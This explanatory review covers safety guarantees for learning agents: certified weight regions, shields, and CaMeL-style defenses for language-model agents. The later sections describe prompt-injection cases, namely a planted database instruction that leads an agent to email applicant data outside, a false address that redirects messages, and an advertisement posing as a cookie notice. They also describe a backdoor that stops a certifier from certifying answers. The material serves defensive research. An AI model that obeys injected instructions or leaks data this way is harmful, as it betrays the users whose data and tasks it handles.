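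The researchers tested SafeAdapt on two small grid games. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a lake without falling into holes, which are in different places in the old and new tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. They compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old task. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, but it can't move the weights outside a box. The figures are averages, taken over ten training runs for the smaller grids.

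| Game | Method | Critical states with a safe action | Safe trajectories, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | Unconstrained | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
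| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 × 8 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | Unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5 × 5 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On the 4 × 4 lake, unconstrained training left the agent with an unsafe action in only 12 percent of critical states, but those actions made 90 percent of its trajectories unsafe. In Poisoned Apple, all trajectories were safe even without a guarantee, because the agents did not reach the states where they would have chosen unsafe actions. SafeAdapt removed those unsafe choices too, which would matter if the agent started somewhere else.

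SafeAdapt does not guarantee that the agent stays competent at the old task. On the 4 × 4 lake, the agent's average reward on that task fell from 1.00 to 0.90, although every trajectory was safe. An agent can avoid the holes without reaching the goal, for example by walking into the edge of the grid forever.

### What SafeAdapt assumes

The guarantee requires a finite set of states that a program can list. This is easy for the 64 positions of an 8 × 8 grid, but an agent with many sensors or a camera has far too many possible observations to list. A verifier could try to cover continuous states with small boxes, as the Lyapunov proofs do, but it would have to account for ranges of both states and weights at once. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states for future work.

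The list of unsafe actions must also be complete. If the engineer leaves out a hole, the theorem still holds for the list, but the agent may walk into that hole. The researchers say that engineers can often specify forbidden actions without fully knowing how the environment works. This is plausible for the grid games, where a rule such as "never step toward an adjacent hole" covers every case. It is less plausible for a tool-using agent, because whether a command is harmful may depend on things the agent's operators have not thought of.

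Every critical state must also have at least one safe action, but some states have none. Suppose the ice is slippery, so that the agent sometimes slides at right angles to the direction it chose. If there are holes to its right and below it, moving left could send it into the hole below, and moving up could send it into the hole on its right, so no action is safe. The same problem occurs when a cart is moving too fast to stop before a wall. The engineer would have to mark such states as unsafe too, then work backward to find the actions that lead to them, which requires a model of the environment. The researchers suggest that a shield could supply labels that take these later dangers into account.

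The guarantee holds only if the agent always takes its most probable action. If the two safe actions have a combined probability of just over 2/3, an agent that sampled from its probabilities could act unsafely almost a third of the time. Over ten such states, its chance of staying safe could be as low as 1.7 percent. Sharpening can hide an even greater risk, since policy A passes the sharpened test but would take the unsafe action 40 percent of the time if it sampled from its original probabilities. Reinforcement learning usually relies on some random choice to discover better actions, so an agent that explores while it works would not have this guarantee.

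Finally, the guarantee covers only the old task. The agent may fall into any of the new lake's holes while learning to cross it. The box keeps the agent from forgetting where the old holes are, which is useful if it has to return to the old lake. But if the old lake changes, the list no longer matches it. In Frozen Lake, the agent's input also includes a label for the current task, so the proof covers the old lake only when that label is correct.

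### Certified bounds on training itself

Projection limits where training can go. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead computes where ordinary training could end up if someone had tampered with the data. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, starts from the exact initial weights. At each step, it bounds how much each weight could change if an attacker had altered up to n examples in the current batch and in each earlier one. The final box contains every weight setting the attacker could have caused. A verifier can then check a property for the whole box, as it would for a locally invariant domain.

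If this box lies inside a certified region, the engineer knows that no permitted tampering can make training break the guarantee, and projection is unnecessary. But interval bounds grow quickly over many training steps. Consider a model with one weight w, which training moves toward the average label ȳ of each batch:

w ← w − 0.1(w − ȳ).

Suppose the attacker can change one label by up to 1 in each batch of 100. This moves ȳ by at most 0.01 and w by at most 0.001 per step. Each step also removes 10 percent of any existing error, so the total error never exceeds 0.01. Interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of w as unrelated, so its bound instead grows by 10 percent per step, plus the new 0.001, and reaches about 138 after 100 steps. With batches of 10,000 and only ten steps, the bound would be 0.00016. The method therefore often needs larger batches or fewer passes through the data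 than usual.

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning the final part of a network that detects disease in retinal scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing a disease the network had not seen. The attacker had to mislabel about 600 of these 3,000 new scans per batch, or 20 percent, before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the level of the original network. The method also bounded the errors of a network that predicts steering angles from camera images, after its final layers were fine-tuned on a video with difficult lighting. Computing the bounds usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

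Allowing changes to the input as well made the results much weaker. For the retina network, allowing a change of just 0.009 to the scans lowered certified accuracy below 50 percent, even with clean training data. On handwritten digits, the method never certified more than an approach that trains thousands of separate networks on different parts of the data and takes a vote. That approach needs far more storage, but it does not have to bound the weights throughout training.

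A successor, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), also covers cases where training data is removed or replaced. It can therefore bound how much a model's predictions would change if people's data were deleted at their request. The paper also describes exact bounds based on mixed-integer programming, which are tighter than interval bounds but NP-hard to compute.

Both papers assume a fixed data order, fixed initial weights and fixed training settings. An agent that learns from its own experience violates the first assumption, because a small change in its weights can change its next action and therefore the data it collects. The bounds would also have to account for the environment's response, as the safety proofs for controllers do.

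Theorists have also bounded forgetting without computing a box of weights. Earlier guarantees of this kind depend on particular approximations, network designs or relationships between tasks, according to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026), which analyzes training without assuming a specific network design.

### Room to learn

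A larger region gives the network more room to learn, but the worst weights in it perform worse, so the engineer has to balance the region's size against the guaranteed accuracy. In InterContiNet's tests on images of clothing, stricter guarantees made the network forget less but learn new tasks less well.

Depth makes this choice harder. Suppose the output of the earlier chain of units with weights of 1 must stay at least half its original size. With one unit, the weight can fall by 0.5. With ten units, each weight can fall by only 0.067, and with 50 units by 0.014. These limits are exact. In real networks, interval bounds are loose, which makes the certified ranges even smaller. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the early layers of a deep network to become almost fixed, leaving most of the room for change in the last layers. Such a network can learn new ways to use the features it already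 detects but may not be able to learn to detect new ones.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose zonotopes as well as boxes. Zonotopes can have slanted sides, so they could follow an edge like the controller's 2w₁ + w₂ = 0. Tighter bounds than IBP could also certify larger regions, but they would take longer to compute.

Even the largest safe region may not contain a good policy for the new task, and Anisimov and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee one. If the task needs weights outside the region, projection keeps moving the weights back to the region's edge, and more data will not help. The engineer then has to find a new region around different weights and wait for the verifier again.

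## Guarantees placed outside the learned weights

A certified weight region keeps an agent safe by restricting what it can learn. Engineers can instead leave the weights free and put a separate program, called a shield, between the agent and its environment to block any action it cannot show to be safe. The safety proof does not depend on the weights, so updating them cannot invalidate it. Anisimov and colleagues accept that a shield can keep an agent safe after any retraining, but note that it does not certify the policy itself. It may also hide that the policy no longer acts safely on its own.

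### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, and 0 to 1 liters per second flow out. To limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds.

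These ranges are the model of the environment. The engineer turns the model into a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the shield chooses the valve setting. A program starts with all the safe states and removes any state where, whatever the valve setting, the environment could force the water level out of the remaining set. It repeats this until it finds no more states to remove. The remaining states form a forward invariant set, like the one a barrier function describes. The shield permits an action only if every possible result lies in this set.

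For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds at 2 liters per second could add 6 liters. It also forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 liters, because the tank could lose 3 liters before the valve may open again. Between these levels, the agent can open or close the valve freely, so long as it respects the three-second rule.

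The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or it can replace the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. Replacement works even with an already trained policy that was never designed for a shield. But if the agent receives the reward for the replacement, training gives it no incentive to stop proposing the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say the shield has to stay on after training.

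Run-time assurance is a related method for machines such as aircraft. Engineers first prove that a simple backup controller keeps the machine safe when it starts from any state in some region. A monitor then computes which states each of the learned controller's actions could lead to. If all of those states are in the region, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the backup takes over.

The cart must not reach the wall at 10. The monitor allows "forward" only at readings below 8.5 and otherwise uses the backup action, "move back 1". The always-forward policy had hit the wall despite having a certificate at every reading. With the monitor, the cart never reaches 10, however the policy is retrained. But the always-forward policy does nothing useful, because the cart moves back and forth near the wall forever.

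### Shields for uncertain models

The tank's shield needs only flow ranges. Many environments are random, and a shield that blocked every action that could lead to an accident might leave the agent with no allowed actions. Probabilistic shields allow a small risk, but computing them normally requires the probability of each outcome.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities from samples. For each action in each state, they compute a range for the probability of every next state, with 95 percent confidence that all the ranges contain the true probabilities. The shield assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges.

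This takes a lot of data. Suppose a model has 1,000 unknown probabilities, and an action has never led to an accident in 100 tries. The shield must still allow for an accident probability of up to about 10 percent. After 10,000 tries without an accident, that limit falls to about 0.1 percent.

In tests with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state, the shields met the required probability of safety whenever the method could construct one, though it sometimes couldn't when there were too few samples. Shields that used the best single estimate of each probability often led to more reward, but frequently missed the safety requirement when samples were limited. One of the larger tasks had 44,440 possible observations, which the researchers reduced to 2,222 states that mattered for safety.

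All of these samples came from a simulator. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead improve the shield while the agent learns. They assume that engineers know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely each one is. The shield blocks any action with an estimated risk above 5 percent of reaching an unsafe state within 100 steps. If every action is above that limit, it allows the safest action and those close to it in risk.

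The adaptive shield was tested on five tasks with 202 to 2,000 states. In the largest task, an agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes. The adaptive shield reduced this to about 4 percent, but the average reward fell from 30.35 to 8.27. A shield given the true probabilities had a similar rate of unsafe episodes and an average reward of 19.86. Uncertainty about the model therefore eliminated more than half of the reward that was possible with a shield.

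In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. When the shield's lookahead was 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1 percent of episodes. A lookahead of 100 steps reduced this to zero.

More caution does not always produce a safer policy. In an aircraft task, the cautious shield kept the agent on a mediocre route that it knew well, because unexplored routes looked more dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and take a random action 5 percent of the time. This helps the agent learn the model, but the shield does not protect it during those steps.

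Software can sometimes generate the environment model that a shield requires. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this automatically for a simulated grid world, then computes the shield once, before training. The same approach doesn't carry over to a factory or a hospital, which has no source code from which to generate a model.

### Limiting what a language-model agent can do

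Engineers building language-model agents can avoid modeling the world by restricting how information moves through the agent's software. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses this approach against prompt injection.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but no emails, web pages or other untrusted text. It writes a short program that lists the steps of the task. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts information from it, but it cannot use tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a set of policies before making it.

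An email that contains the instruction "forward all files to this address" therefore doesn't add that step to the program, but it can still supply a false value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks up Bob's email address in a message channel and writes to him. Someone who posts a false address there can redirect the message without changing any step. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the redirected message.

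The restrictions can also block harmless work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 attack-free office tasks from AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection. CaMeL and their own system both blocked 17 of them.

Estimates of how much CaMeL's protections reduce task performance vary widely. According to the survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL, which stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 of those tasks but did not stop every attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on banking tasks.

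More capable models seem to lose less task success under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on multi-step professional tasks with the policy checks turned off. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

Tracking the origin of an agent's data can also reduce the need for human approval. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents with this tracking needed approval less often than an agent without it, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, and completed as many tasks.

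### When protected agents work together

CaMeL's guarantee does not carry over to a group of agents, even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator asks a database agent for information about job applicants, then asks a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent treated the instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its program.

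Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This lowered the success rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 tests per model and setup.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
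| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that in a large separate study, stronger attacks succeeded against every frontier model. Resistance learned in training could also change with the next update. The tests in *Bounded Agents* (2026) remove this uncertainty by assuming the model already obeys the attacker. The researchers insert the malicious tool call themselves, so the outcome depends mainly on the permission system.

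### Proving that the guard works

A guard outside the weights is still software and can have errors. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. Suppose a program first sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so the interpreter still labels it public. The program can then send it to anyone, which reveals that the balance is high.

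Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that its interpreter prevents such leaks, even when a language model writes the code. Some information can still leak through whether a program finishes. Their agent did about as well on banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

CaMeLoT checks an agent's program before the program runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states, and a model checker examines every possible path through them. It can enforce rules about a whole task, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated". In a computer-security scenario, it caught all seven deliberately unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. It could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. Some of the other six depend on facts available only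 at run time, such as who can read a shared file.

A correct check can still enforce the wrong rule. One rule in this scenario requires the agent to request approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. The example of a safe program requests approval and then disconnects the computer without checking the reply. Unless the approval tool stops the program after a refusal, the rule guarantees only that the agent requested approval.

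### What the guard has to get right

The tank's shield is safe only if its model is correct. At an inflow of 3 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters could bring the level to 102 before the valve may close. The theorem would still be true, because that inflow is outside the ranges it covers. As with the controllers discussed earlier, a margin can absorb some model error if that error has a known bound.

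The list of hazards must also be complete. The tank's shield prevents overflow, but it would let the agent serve scalding water, because no rule covers temperature. A longer list reduces this risk, though the designers still have to think of each hazard.

The fallback must be available and safe whenever the guard switches to it. The cart's backup fails if someone parks another cart behind it. Stopping is a good fallback for many robots but not for an aircraft in flight, and refusing to act can do harm if the agent is supposed to deliver medicine.

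Finally, the guard must be able to determine what each action it checks will do. A call to a payment tool specifies an amount and a recipient, so a policy can limit both. But an agent that operates a computer through its screen issues commands such as "click at this position". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen.

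One adaptation of CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen has the privileged model plan for many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models. An attacker cannot add a branch but can influence which one the agent takes. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice, so that the planned step "close the cookie notice" opens the attacker's site.

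### Forcing a system into its fallback

Some systems run a verifier on each input and use the network's answer only when the verifier certifies it. Otherwise they ask a person or switch to a simpler method. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can exploit this arrangement without making any certificate false.

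The attacker tampers with training so that the network passes its evaluation, but the verifier can no longer certify its answers when a hidden trigger appears. Adding 1 percent malicious examples to the training data cut the share of answers the verifier could certify by up to 95 percentage points. The existing backdoor defenses that Lorenz and colleagues adapted had little or no effect.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and normally leaves 50 to a human operator. If the certified share falls from 95 percent to zero, the operator has to make all 1,000. Either most decisions wait or the operator approves them with little scrutiny. A fallback that is safe for occasional use may therefore be unsafe for routine use. Even without an attacker, Brorholt and colleagues' shields relied mostly on their fallback rule for the first 1,000 episodes because the model was still too uncertain.

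### What local certificates can add

A shield requires the current state as input, and in many machines a neural network estimates that state from camera images. Local certificates can help bound the estimate's error. Suppose a network's estimate of the water level in the tank is off by 0.4 liters on one image, and a certificate shows that changes within the perturbation set move the estimate by at most 0.6 liters. If the true level is the same in all those images, the total error on them is at most 1 liter. The shield can allow for this error by blocking the valve from opening when the reading is above 92 liters, instead of 93.

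The certificate provides only the 0.6. Someone has to measure the 0.4, and the guarantee covers only images in the certified set. The proof also depends on learned weights again, because retraining the camera network would void the certificate. The engineer can keep the certificate valid by freezing the camera network and letting only the policy learn, since the shield protects against changes in the policy.

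This would not solve the problem of the fake cookie notice, because the attacker controls everything in the advertisement and the change is therefore not small. Also, no verifier can yet certify the large vision models that read screens.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 proposal extends this approach to much more capable AI. They ask for a world model, a specification and a verifier, all of which a shield already has. They want a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of serious harm, for systems that act in settings far more complicated than a water tank.

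Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such guarantees will not be strong enough for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so how well it applies to the physical world depends on the model and on measurements of the starting conditions. For example, proving that a DNA sequence cannot harm people would require an extraordinarily detailed model of the human body. Dickson also doubts that AI will make such modeling possible before the dangers arrive.

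Part of the reply is that the model need not be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent uncertainty explicitly, and the robust shields do this with ranges of probability. This answers the objection when engineers know what can happen but not how often. It is less convincing for the DNA sequence, because engineers may not know all the ways it could cause harm.

Another option is to narrow the agent's permissions until a simple model is enough. A DNA synthesizer that makes only sequences on an approved list needs no model of the human body, though it cannot make a new medicine until someone approves the sequence. CaMeL makes a similar trade by preventing emails from adding steps to a task. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against guarantees for agents with broad freedom to act, the same agents that Dalrymple and colleagues most want to make safe.

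Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency began funding this line of work in 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI program. The shields tested in 2026 cover up to a few thousand safety-relevant states, and Garby and colleagues' theorem covers the flow of information inside an agent's software. Neither includes a model of what happens after an email reaches its reader. Better automated provers would reduce the verifier's work, but someone would still have to establish that the world model is accurate and that the specification covers every serious harm.
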